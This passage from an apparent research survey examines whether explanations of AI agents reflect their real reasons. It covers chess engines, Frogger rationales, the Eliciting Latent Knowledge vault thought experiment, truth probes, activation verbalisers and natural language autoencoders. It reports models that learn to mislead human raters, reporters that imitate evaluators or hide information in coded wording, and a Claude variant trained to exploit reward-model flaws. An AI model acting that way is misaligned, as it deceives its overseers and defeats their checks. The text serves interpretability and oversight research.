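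Two other systems skip the named concepts and connect the engine's internal activity directly to a language model. Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, trained one language model with Leela's internal activity and a text version of its output, and another with the text alone. The text-only model hardly improved at commentary during training, and people found more insight and depth in the commentary from the model that also received Leela's activity. A text summary of Leela's output therefore leaves out something useful, but we can't tell from people's preferences whether the extra insight matches Leela's reasons.

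Bhaskar and colleagues' system, QUEEN, also reads Leela's activity, but it recommends and explains its own moves. It started from explanations written by GPT-5.6-Sol and then trained for seven rounds on its own analysis, with Stockfish filtering out mistakes. Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the 2730 of the median grandmaster on the chess site Lichess. To test whether QUEEN was merely copying Leela's choice and adding an explanation afterwards, the researchers gave it 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves. It chose a different move from Leela in 53.8% of them, which is good evidence that it doesn't simply copy Leela. When the two differ, QUEEN explains its own move and not why Leela chose another.

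QUEEN's playing strength doesn't show that its explanations describe what its moves depend on. Another version started from template explanations based on Stockfish's old hand-written evaluator. After three rounds of training, it had reached a rating of 2497, compared with 2346 for the original at the same stage. The two versions made similar progress in play even though they explained chess in different ways.

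### Ideas without a ready name

Kim and colleagues could find only concepts already named in Stockfish 8. Unlike the Sokoban software, their system gave no warning when the vocabulary was insufficient. Schut and colleagues started without named concepts. They compared the line AlphaZero chose with lines its search had considered and rejected, and looked for a pattern of activity that was stronger in the chosen line.

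The network's activity after t moves is a list of numbers, zₜ. A concept is a list of weights, v, of the same length. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives the concept's score, v·zₜ. The method looks for weights, not all zero, that satisfy

v · zₜ(chosen) ≥ v · zₜ(rejected) at every step t

and it prefers weights with a small total size, which leaves most of them at zero. When AlphaZero seems to be avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

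The real lists of activity have thousands of numbers, but suppose they have only three, (4, 1, 2) for the chosen line and (1, 3, 2) for a rejected one. The weights (1, 0, 0) satisfy the condition because 4 is more than 1, and the weights (0, −1, 0) satisfy it because −1 is more than −3. A second rejected line with activity (2, 0, 2) rules out the second set of weights, since −1 is less than 0, but not the first, since 4 is more than 2. Schut and colleagues therefore used several rejected lines for each concept.

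Most of the concepts the researchers found were of no use, so they applied two filters. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took positions where it favoured AlphaZero's chosen line and used some of them to train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They then checked whether this student agreed with the full version more often on the remaining positions, and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. To test for novelty, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the concept better than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original set.

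Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. They attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's lines for them, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the lines and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, one of them from 0 out of 12 to 5 out of 12. Results got better for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2.

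The puzzles tested simulatability because the grandmasters had to predict AlphaZero's moves, but the grandmasters had learned from examples instead of an explanation in words. The study is small, and Schut and colleagues admit that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied random AlphaZero puzzles, like the one for the student network, would help rule this out.

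One puzzle shows why commentary struggles with such ideas. A grandmaster wanted to make a natural move, developing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero instead put the bishop on g5, then retreated it to e3 after Black attacked it by pushing a pawn to h6. Several moves later White gave up the queen, which worked only because the pawn on h6 had weakened Black's king. The comment "The bishop move develops a piece" would pass a check against the board, but it is equally true of the move AlphaZero rejected, so it can't explain the choice.

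In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term aims, but acknowledge that their descriptions may not capture it fully and that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. Their method produces no written description, unlike later methods in which one network describes another's activity in words. An overseer that called the concept "sacrifice" or "gaining space" would be choosing the nearest human term, and a reader couldn't tell how much of the concept that term left out.

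The concepts are more closely tied to AlphaZero's choices than Kim and colleagues' concepts are to Leela's, because they come from comparing lines that AlphaZero chose with lines it rejected. A pattern could still accompany good lines without influencing the choice. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, addressed this by amplifying a concept inside the network, which changed AlphaZero's moves. This is evidence that the network uses the pattern, but not that any particular English phrase describes it.

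A phrase could be tested as the puzzles were, by giving it to players and seeing whether they predict the engine's moves better. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, found that verbal descriptions can convey an engine's strategy to both people and language models. They also found that descriptions made only of concepts have limits, and that testing a description beyond the engine's expected line matters. A description of AlphaZero's bishop move, for example, should help a player choose a plan even if Black leaves the pawn on h7.

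## Explainers trained on human reasons or on approval

The language models that commented on chess learned what counts as a good reason from general text. Researchers can also train a model specifically to explain an agent. Its explanations then depend on what the training rewards, and so far nobody has had a list of the agent's true reasons to base those rewards on.

### Reasons borrowed from Frogger players

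In the arcade game Frogger, a frog crosses a busy road and then a river, jumping from log to log. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to explain moves in this game "as if a human had performed the behavior". Twelve people played while thinking aloud, which gave 225 pairs of a move and a reason. The researchers turned these into a grammar that could produce a reason for any move, and trained a translation network on the grammar's output. The network received a move and the board before and after it, and produced a sentence.

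On moves held back from training, the sentence matched the correct grammar rule 69% to 80% of the time, depending on the map, compared with 17% to 20% for always using the most common rule. The score measures whether the network gave the kind of reason the players gave, so it doesn't depend on what drove the agent.

*Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) dropped the grammar and trained a network on more than 2,000 spoken reasons from 60 players. The game paused for ten seconds after each move so the player could explain it. The network's input was the board, the frog's position, its latest move and its remaining lives. Suppose one agent moves up because it has learned to avoid cars, and another moves up whatever is in front of it. On a clear road, the network will give the same reason for both, that the path ahead was safe. That reason is necessarily a projection,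 because it comes from human players and nothing in the input describes how the agent chooses.

Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that their rationales need not reveal the agent's true decision process, and suggest adding other kinds of explanation where accuracy matters. They wanted reasons that non-experts would find natural, and ratings from 128 people suggest they succeeded. For five moves, the raters preferred the network's reasons to ones picked at random from the collection, though they liked the best human reasons more. But human players had made the five moves, so the ratings couldn't show whether the reasons fitted any agent.

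In the 2017 study, 53 people watched three robots make identical moves. One robot gave reasons, one announced its moves, and one displayed the numerical values of its options. Participants most often ranked the robot that gave reasons first, and one said it felt "like a friend rather than a robot". They most often ranked the robot that displayed numbers last, although numbers like those are the closest of the three to what a trained agent uses to choose.

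The 2019 study also compared two versions of the network. One received only a 7×7 window around the frog, which the researchers had found was enough for a trained agent to play well, and the other received the whole board. When asked which version gave them more confidence in the agent, 48 people chose the whole-board version, often because it seemed to plan further ahead, and 15 chose the other. If the agent sees only the window, an explanation that mentions logs outside it can't be the true reason for the agent's move.

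### The translator and the human simulator

The Frogger network was not designed to report an agent's own reasons. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask whether training could produce a model that reports information held inside another model. They wrote for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation.

They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the *predictor*, works out the effects of a sequence of actions and predicts what the camera would show. People watch the predicted video and judge whether the plan looks good. Some plans might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera, so that the video looks fine. To predict that video correctly, the predictor presumably has to represent the theft somewhere in its internal activity. The researchers therefore add a *reporter*, which reads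 that activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

Training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. A *human simulator* answers with what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. The table shows what each would answer in four cases, only the first three of which occur in training.

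| What happens | What a person would believe | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Diamond is there | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Diamond is gone | "No" | "No" |
| A thief tapes a crooked photo over the lens and takes it | Diamond is gone | "No" | "No" |
| A thief fits a perfect fake screen and takes it | Diamond is there | "No" | "Yes" |

If people label all 1,000 training cases correctly, both reporters score 100%, so the score gives no reason to prefer the translator. If people make ten predictable mistakes, the simulator copies them and still scores 100%, while the translator scores 99%, so training favours the simulator.

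Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into theorems. They call an answer y to a question about Y *honest* if no other answer is more probable in the agent's own model:

P(Y = y | what the agent observes, M_A) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the agent observes, M_A), for every other answer y′

If the predictor gives theft a 95% probability, "No" is an honest answer even if the diamond is in the room. Friedl and colleagues proved that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that does as well as possible by the evaluator's feedback in all circumstances will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, training can still produce a simulator, as long as the training method has no preference among agents that perform equally well.

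The second theorem doesn't establish how likely that outcome is. It also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the agent or favour some kinds of solution over others. Both theorems assume that people and the agent describe the world with the same variables, which makes translation easier than it may be in practice.

### Remedies and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues tested each remedy on paper by looking for a conceivable case in which training would still produce a bad reporter.

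| Remedy | How a bad reporter could survive |
|---|---|
| Let one person operate the vault, try to fool the others, and label what really happened | It simulates an extremely careful person, who would see through any human trick but not through one that relies on unknown physics |
| Use AI assistants to teach people enough to label harder cases | Teaching people everything the predictor knows may cost far more computation than training the predictor |
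| Prefer simpler reporters | The simulator needs only a model of a person, while the translator may have to grow with the predictor |
| Prefer faster reporters | With a huge predictor, simulating a person may be quicker than translating |
| Penalise answers that are inconsistent across cases | It keeps its answers consistent as far as people can check |

Another remedy relies on the order in which the predictor works things out. It has to establish that the thief took the diamond before it can establish whether any later clue will appear on camera, so a penalty for using late results should favour the translator. The counterexample is a thief who first tampers with the camera and will then take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the thief has tampered with the camera, the predictor can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it is. The reporter can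 therefore answer earliest, and keep the penalty lowest, by reporting what people will believe.

The Alignment Research Center invited other people to propose remedies, received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. Its *ELK prize results* report a counterexample to every main family of ideas. Several people suggested rewarding the reporter when its answers helped a second AI system with some task, since true answers should be useful. But the reporter could pass information to the second system through its choice of words, even if the answers were false. Limiting it to short answers doesn't fully prevent this, because it could encode information in its answers to questions that people can't check.

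A counterexample of this kind shows that a remedy isn't guaranteed to work, and several of these counterexamples require unusual predictors. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter ordinary training would find.

### What experiments have found since

Training on approval can teach a model to convince people without making it more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people are likely to approve of. Approval rose, but correctness did not necessarily improve, and people accepted wrong answers more often. Models trained with a more accurate reward misled people far less, which suggests that errors in the reward were the cause.

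However, models don't always copy their supervisors' mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports that when strong models were trained on labels from weaker ones, the strongest students imitated the supervisor's mistakes less than smaller students did. The researchers caution that future models may be very good at imitating people, which would make human mistakes easier to copy.

There is also evidence that a network can represent the truth while giving a different answer. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained Bob. For example, when checking addition for Bob, the model learned to accept a sum whose first digit was one too high. They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier applied to the model's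 internal activity, on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones.

Each probe's score is how often it ranks a true statement above a false one, where 0.5 is chance. Probes trained on Bob's answers averaged 0.53, and probes trained on the truth in Alice's contexts averaged 0.87. The best method recovered 75% of that gap, which puts it at about 0.79. On Alice's questions, the truth and the model's answer are the same, so the probe could have learned to predict the answer, but it mostly tracked what the model represents as true.

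Later work gives less reason to leave this to chance. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains why a probe can fail if its training cases never separate the truth from the answer the model is supposed to give. It cites two groups whose probes scored about 0.37, worse than guessing. A probe trained on a mixture that did separate them scored 1.0. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on one ordinary kind of true statement worked on other kinds, but did poorly when the model lied to please a user or when the user expected a falsehood. Training on all the kinds together solved the problem. Both remedies need examples in which people know the truth and the model says something else. The vault is difficult because people have no such examples for the cases that matter.

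Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, told a language model about its evaluator's weaknesses while training it to judge whether a user's answer to an addition problem was correct. Each training prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed, and the reward for wrongly agreeing with the user varied accordingly, from 0.5 to 1.5. After training, the researchers told the model that the evaluator couldn't be swayed at all. The model then wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% after training without these statements, although three of the nine runs failed to improve.

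This is easier than the vault problem because the feedback favored truth over agreement in part of the training. Correctly rejecting a wrong answer always earned a reward of 1, while wrongly agreeing sometimes earned less. The vault's evaluators can't give such feedback when a fake screen is perfect.

Researchers might also detect a simulator by changing its beliefs about the evaluator. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes teaching a model that its grader prefers one style of code and its user another, and then seeing which style it writes. A similar test could work for an explainer of the search-and-rescue agents, changing the judge where the replacement test changes the agent. Researchers could teach the explainer that its judges expect engineers to head for rubble, and then show it records of an engineer that explores first. If its explanations shifted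 towards rubble, it would be following the judges' expectations.

### Rewarding explanations that reveal the decision

Yang et al. reward an explanation if it helps a judge work out what the agent decided, rather than asking the judge whether it sounds right.

1. The explainer, a language model, receives the context but not the decision. In battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, the context is the preceding states, actions and rewards. The prompt asks it to analyse the reasoning behind the agent's decision.
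2. Three other language models read the context and the explanation. Each gives every possible decision a score for how likely it is to come next after "Thus, the decision is".
3. A *flow model*, a network that turns random noise into samples from a learned distribution, learns to produce such scores. It trains only on explanations after which a judge gave the agent's actual decision the highest score.
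4. The reward is the flow model's score for the actual decision, averaged over several noise samples. Each sentence earns the change it makes to that score, and the explanation earns a further 1 at the end if the predicted decision is correct.

Suppose a StarCraft unit retreated, and the flow model initially gives "retreat" a score of 0.3. If the first sentence of the explanation raises the score to 0.4 and the second raises it to 0.9, their rewards are 0.1 and 0.5. The rewards always add up to the final score minus the initial one, which is 0.6 here.

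The agent's decision therefore enters training at three points, without the agent's reason for it. The decision determines which option's score counts toward the reward and which examples the flow model learns from. The explainer also starts by imitating explanations that another language model, o1-mini, wrote with the decision in its prompt.

Yang et al. tested the explanations by measuring how often GPT-4o could infer the actual decision from them. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on professional subjects, and MathQA is a set on mathematics.

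| Explanations from | StarCraft | MMLU | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, with no extra training | 45.5% | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| Training on the judges' scores directly | 64.0% | 70.3% | 69.4% |
| Best other training method | 72.2% | 75.3% | 76.3% |
| Training with the flow model | 76.4% | 77.2% | 80.4% |

In another test on MathQA, 45 people each read three samples. They identified the decision 89% of the time with these explanations and 64% with those from the best competing method.

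The results on MMLU and MathQA provide little evidence about whether the explainer describes an agent. In the published MMLU examples, the "decision" is the correct answer. In one, a patient has lost sensation in her thigh, and training changes the explanation from one that supports a wrong diagnosis to one that supports the right one. The explainer has become better at medicine, and its explanation is true of the task, but it would be wrong about a student who had picked the wrong diagnosis.

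StarCraft is a better test because the decisions come from a game-playing agent. The trained explainer outscores o3-mini by 31 percentage points there, compared with 6.5 on each set of questions. Some of that gain probably comes from learning how this particular agent plays. But with the decision hidden, GPT-4o inferred the wrong one in almost a quarter of cases, so a user who asks why a unit retreated may get an argument for attacking.

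### Earning the reward without the reason

The simplest way to earn the reward would be to guess the decision and state it. For example, "The unit will retreat" would raise the score for "retreat" without explaining anything. Yang et al. checked for this *answer leakage* by masking every explicit statement of the decision before GPT-4o read the explanation. Accuracy fell by only 2.1 percentage points on StarCraft, 1.8 on MMLU and 3.6 on MathQA.

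Masking removes only the most obvious leaks. Yang et al. note that the decision usually remained clear from the rest of the explanation, such as a detailed calculation. A calculation is a legitimate argument for a mathematical answer, but an explanation can also reveal the decision without supporting it. For example, "attacking and waiting would both be mistakes" gives away "retreat" but offers no reason for it. The explainer and the flow model could also develop a private code, like the one in the Alignment Research Center's counterexample, because the two train in turns and the flow model processes the explanation through the explainer's internal activity. The results make it unlikely that the explanations convey the decision mainly through such a code, because GPT-4o and the human readers weren't part of that training and could still infer the decision.

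Because the explainer never sees the decision, it can leak only its own prediction. A correct prediction may come with a wrong reason, as with GPT-4's predictions about the Fixed search-and-rescue agents.

Shared expectations are harder to rule out. The StarCraft unit might, for example, retreat at step 40 of every battle, whatever its health, and happen to have low health at step 40 of this one. The explanation "Its health is low" might raise the judge's score for "retreat" to 0.9, because units usually retreat when their health is low. The true explanation might raise it only to 0.7, because a fixed retreat step is unusual. The false explanation would then get the higher reward, even though both point to the right decision and neither states it.

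The flow model doesn't correct this. Yang et al. use it because the judges are imperfect substitutes for people, and they prove a limit on the remaining error. If the judges' scores equal human judgements plus Gaussian noise, then

distance from human judgements ≤ ε + L · √|A| · |σ − σᵣ|

Here ε is how far the flow model is from reproducing the judges' scores, |A| is the number of possible decisions, σᵣ is the size of the judges' noise, σ is the researchers' guess at σᵣ, and L is usually close to 1. With four decisions, σ = 1 and σᵣ = 0.8, the second term is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Without the flow model, it would be 2 × 0.8 = 1.6.

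The theorem treats the judges' errors as random. If all three judges assume that units retreat because of low health, they share an error that doesn't average out. The formula measures the distance from what people would infer, so even a perfect flow model would reward the explanation that best fits people's expectations. If those expectations are wrong about the agent, the human simulator gets a higher reward than the translator.

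A stricter reward would depend on how well the explanation predicts the agent's behavior in a second situation, where the possible reasons lead to different decisions. The judge could read "It retreats because its health is low" and then predict what the unit does at step 40 with full health. The false explanation would lead to the wrong prediction and lose the reward. Someone would still have to think to vary the health and the step separately, and run the agent to see what it does.

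## Reading one network's activations with another

An explainer that sees only behaviour can be rewarded for giving the reason people expect. Access to the agent's internal activity might prevent this, because a StarCraft unit that always retreats at step 40 should have different internal activity from one that retreats when its health is low. Researchers have therefore trained or prompted one language model to read another's internal activity and describe it in English.

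### How a verbaliser works

A language model splits its input into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs a list of numbers, called an *activation*, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that many of these studies use, has 32 layers, and each of its activations contains 4,096 numbers. Here the agent is the *target*, the model that produces the activations, and the overseer is the *verbaliser*, the model that describes them.

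*Patchscopes* inserts the activation of one token, usually the last, into the verbaliser's forward pass, the computation that turns a prompt into the next word. The prompt might be "The official currency of x", with the activation standing in for x. The verbaliser then completes the sentence as if it had computed that activation itself. This needs no training if the verbaliser is a copy of the model that produced the activation.

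*Latent interpretation tuning* (LIT) inserts the target's activations for every token into the verbaliser and trains it to answer questions about them. For example, the target may have instructions to use metaphors from art and design. The verbaliser doesn't see these instructions, but learns to answer "How will the assistant express itself?" from the activations.

In both methods, the verbaliser draws on its own general knowledge. If the activations show that the input is about New Zealand, the verbaliser can name the New Zealand dollar whether or not the target has learned the country's currency.

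### A baseline that saw only the text

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested both methods on six kinds of question from earlier evaluations of these methods, such as which currency a country uses or which company makes a product. The target and the verbaliser were copies of the same model. As a baseline, the researchers gave that model the input text and the question but no activations. The table shows average accuracy.

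| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

LIT did better than the baseline on some questions, such as which sport an athlete plays (0.84 against 0.76 for Llama 3), and worse on others. The Patchscopes figures are unstable, because running the same evaluation in a different order raised the Llama 3 average to 0.49. But neither method beat the baseline on average, so a good score on these questions is not evidence of privileged access.

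A verbaliser could also recover the input text from the activations. Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild an input from its activations. Given the activations of every token, it rebuilt the text almost perfectly. Given only one token's activations, it tended to get the structure right and the details wrong, for example turning "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". When ordinary Llama 3 answered the questions from text rebuilt from all the activations, it averaged 0.64, the same as LIT. Recovering the text, which later researchers call *text inversion*, would therefore be enough to explain LIT's scores, though this result doesn't prove that LIT works that way.

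An overseer is usually a different model from the agent it explains, so Li and colleagues also trained Ministral to read Llama 3's activations. With LIT, accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.00 on the currency question and from 0.84 to 0.20 on athletes' sports. The answers were often fluent even when they were wrong, such as one that said paella comes from Japan. They accept that better training might have helped.

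*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a system that handles this problem much better by training an *adapter*, a small network that converts the target's activations into a form the verbaliser can use. With a separate adapter for each target, one kind of verbaliser could read models from four families about as well as models read their own activations. However, the test questions concerned the input text, such as a person's profession or the gist of a passage, and the adapter's first training task was to rebuild that text. The results therefore show that one model can read another's activations, but not that it extracts anything from them beyond the input.

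### When the two models know different things

Li and colleagues tested whether a verbaliser's reports reflect the target's training or its own by training only the target on invented facts. They made up 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, kind of music, sport and board game. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and the researchers trained the target on these texts. They made three versions of the facts.

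- In the *original* version, the facts fit the names. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket.
- In the *shuffled* version, the same names have other people's facts. Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes Argentine barbecue and skiing.
- In the *fantasy* version, everything is made up. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays zephyrball.

The target then processed a sentence such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the verbaliser had to predict his country and tastes from the target's activations. The table shows LIT's accuracy with Llama 3 as both target and verbaliser.

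| Facts the target learned | Facts used for marking | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Shuffled | Original | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Fantasy | Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

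The verbaliser failed the replacement test, although the first row looks like a success, at least for countries. When the target had learned shuffled facts, the verbaliser named the country in those facts only 3% of the time, and the country that the name suggests 94% of the time. It seems to have got the name from the activations and the rest from its own knowledge.

The verbaliser may instead have scored 94% by reporting something real about the target. The target is also a language model and had presumably learned which countries such names come from before it read the biographies, so its activations may still have contained that association. The fantasy version avoids this problem because nobody associates Gravos Brixuna with any country. The verbaliser scored zero on that version, although the target had learned the facts well enough to answer direct questions with accuracy ranging from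 50% for board games to 92% for music. However, a target that has only read "My name is Gravos Brixuna" may not yet have retrieved his favourite sport, so its activations may have contained little for the verbaliser to find.

Patchscopes scored higher than LIT on shuffled sports (0.24) and board games (0.27), but it also had more chances, because the researchers inserted each activation at every layer of the verbaliser. They counted a question as correct if any resulting answer was right. When they gave Llama 3 as many tries without activations, it scored 0.19 on both.

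The researchers then reversed the mismatch, using a new fantasy set with 200 people and at most ten possible answers to each question. They trained the verbaliser on the facts, while the target was an ordinary Llama 3 that had not been trained on these people. A verbaliser that reported only information held by the target would have scored zero. LIT averaged 0.27 over the six questions and Patchscopes 0.37. When the target had been trained on the facts too, the averages were 0.24 and 0.35. Training the target made no visible difference to the scores, though the comparison is rough because the second pair of figures comes from people the verbaliser had not been trained on, and guessing among ten answers is sometimes right.

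The reversed mismatch is closest to an overseer's usual situation. A language model has learned what coins are for in video games, whether or not the agent it explains has learned to pursue them.

The reader's assumptions can also affect the answer through the wording of the question. Li and colleagues added wrong suggestions to some questions, such as "I think they play" followed by the wrong sport. Accuracy fell, especially for LIT, even though the activations had not changed.

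All these experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters, and most asked for short factual answers. Li and colleagues don't conclude that verbalisation is impossible, but they call for tests that control where the knowledge comes from. They suggest collecting inputs to which the two models respond differently, then checking whether the verbaliser changes its answer when it receives the target's activations.

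### Verbalisers that find what the text leaves out

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, responded by training verbalisers on about a million examples of more varied tasks. These *activation oracles* had to answer LIT's questions, classify texts, and predict the words just before or after the activations they received. The researchers built their own version of the shuffled test, with 100 invented people. Each oracle was trained only on the original model, and so had not been trained on the facts the researchers later taught a copy. Accuracy was about 14% for the open models, compared with about 5% for an untrained verbaliser, and reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

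Those scores are low, but the facts may have been hard to find. Karvonen and colleagues report that the targets answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but scored near chance on yes-or-no versions. They also acknowledge that their oracles often guess wrong and answer even when they have little basis to.

Clearer evidence comes from targets trained to play the word game Taboo, in which they give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without using it. The word isn't in the input text, so recovering that text doesn't help the verbaliser. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which three targets made from one base model had different secret words but read identical text. A verbaliser trained only on the base model named each target's own word at 12% to 25% of the positions in that text. Only the targets' internals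 differed, so the word must have come from them. This verbaliser passed the kind of replacement test that LIT failed on the shuffled biographies. But a single word that a target was trained to hint at may be much easier to read than the reason for a decision.

Better training questions also help. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, had a language model split a target's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first. The oracle had to answer using activations from the first part. With this and other changes, its score on new tests designed to resist text inversion rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

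These oracles still often invent things. One remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep the answer only if at least eight of the ten agree. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but produced an answer in only 19.4% of cases. Agreement removes random guesses but not projection, because a verbaliser that infers Pakistan from the name Mohammad Aziz may well do so all ten times.

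Other answers are too generic to verify. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which this was true of about half of the written answers. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also hard to interpret, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

### Turning the description back into numbers

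*Natural language autoencoders* (NLAs) are meant to check themselves. In the version that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a verbaliser writes a description of an activation, and a second model, the *reconstructor*, tries to reproduce the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close. The researchers measure success as

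share explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. A description that ignored the activation would score poorly, so training discourages pure projection. Training also involves no question that could suggest an answer.

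But false details can survive if they don't hurt the reconstruction. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that the training does not favour either of two claims that lead to the same reconstruction. If "a text about Korean royal history" is enough for the reconstructor, the verbaliser can add an invented king without being penalised.

The overseer's assumptions also affect how an NLA starts out. Before the main training, both halves learn from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which is told to focus on what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a text. The NLA's first descriptions are therefore based on one model's guesses about another's thoughts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces unknown biases.

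The researchers tested for invented content by comparing claims about the input with the input itself. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the natural language autoencoder (NLA) named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though the effect was too noisy to use for judging single claims. Anthropic says in its plain-language account, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), that its researchers read the descriptions for themes and try to confirm findings by other methods.

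These tests help less against projection, because an overseer's assumptions usually fit the theme, as "rescue" did for the search-and-rescue agents, and may recur at every token. The tests also check only claims about the input, which the user can read anyway.

Evidence is mixed on whether more training leads to more invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, whereas *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that unsupported details increased as the descriptions became more useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final phase in which a language model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. This improved accuracy substantially, but applying the same reward throughout training made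 the descriptions vague and full of hedges.

Claims about the target's plans need to be tested by an experiment on the target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse and adjusting related words, and ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to Claude's activation. Claude changed its rhyme as intended about half the time, usually ending the second line with "mouse" or "house".

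A second experiment suggests that the inserted direction did more than make Claude likelier to write "mouse". The user asked for an odd number, but the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, and it did so more effectively than adding a random direction. The edit named no particular number, so Claude's choice seems to depend on something like the belief that the NLA described.

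### Knowledge that the verbaliser shares with its target

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used an NLA to investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Researchers had trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study of flaws in *reward models*, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit those flaws, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. Anthropic reports that an automated investigator with the NLA, but without the training data, found the motive 12% to 15% of the time. With other tools, it succeeded less than 3% of the time.

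The NLA began as a copy of this target, so it had learned about the fictional study too. In the experiment with invented people, a verbaliser with knowledge of those people gave correct answers about a target that had none. Which copy supplies the fact may not matter to an investigator who only wants to know what the model has learned, but the NLA's own knowledge makes its mention of the study weaker evidence that the target was acting on the study when it added the chocolate.

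A verbaliser that started from an earlier version of the target would not have this problem. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) found that an NLA can be reused on lightly fine-tuned versions of its model without retraining, although reconstruction became noticeably worse for the largest model tested.

Bazzani and Mossing tested more directly whether an NLA can reveal what drove a choice. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. Whenever Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again to see whether the square had influenced the answer. A judge then tried to tell from the NLA's description whether the square had influenced it.

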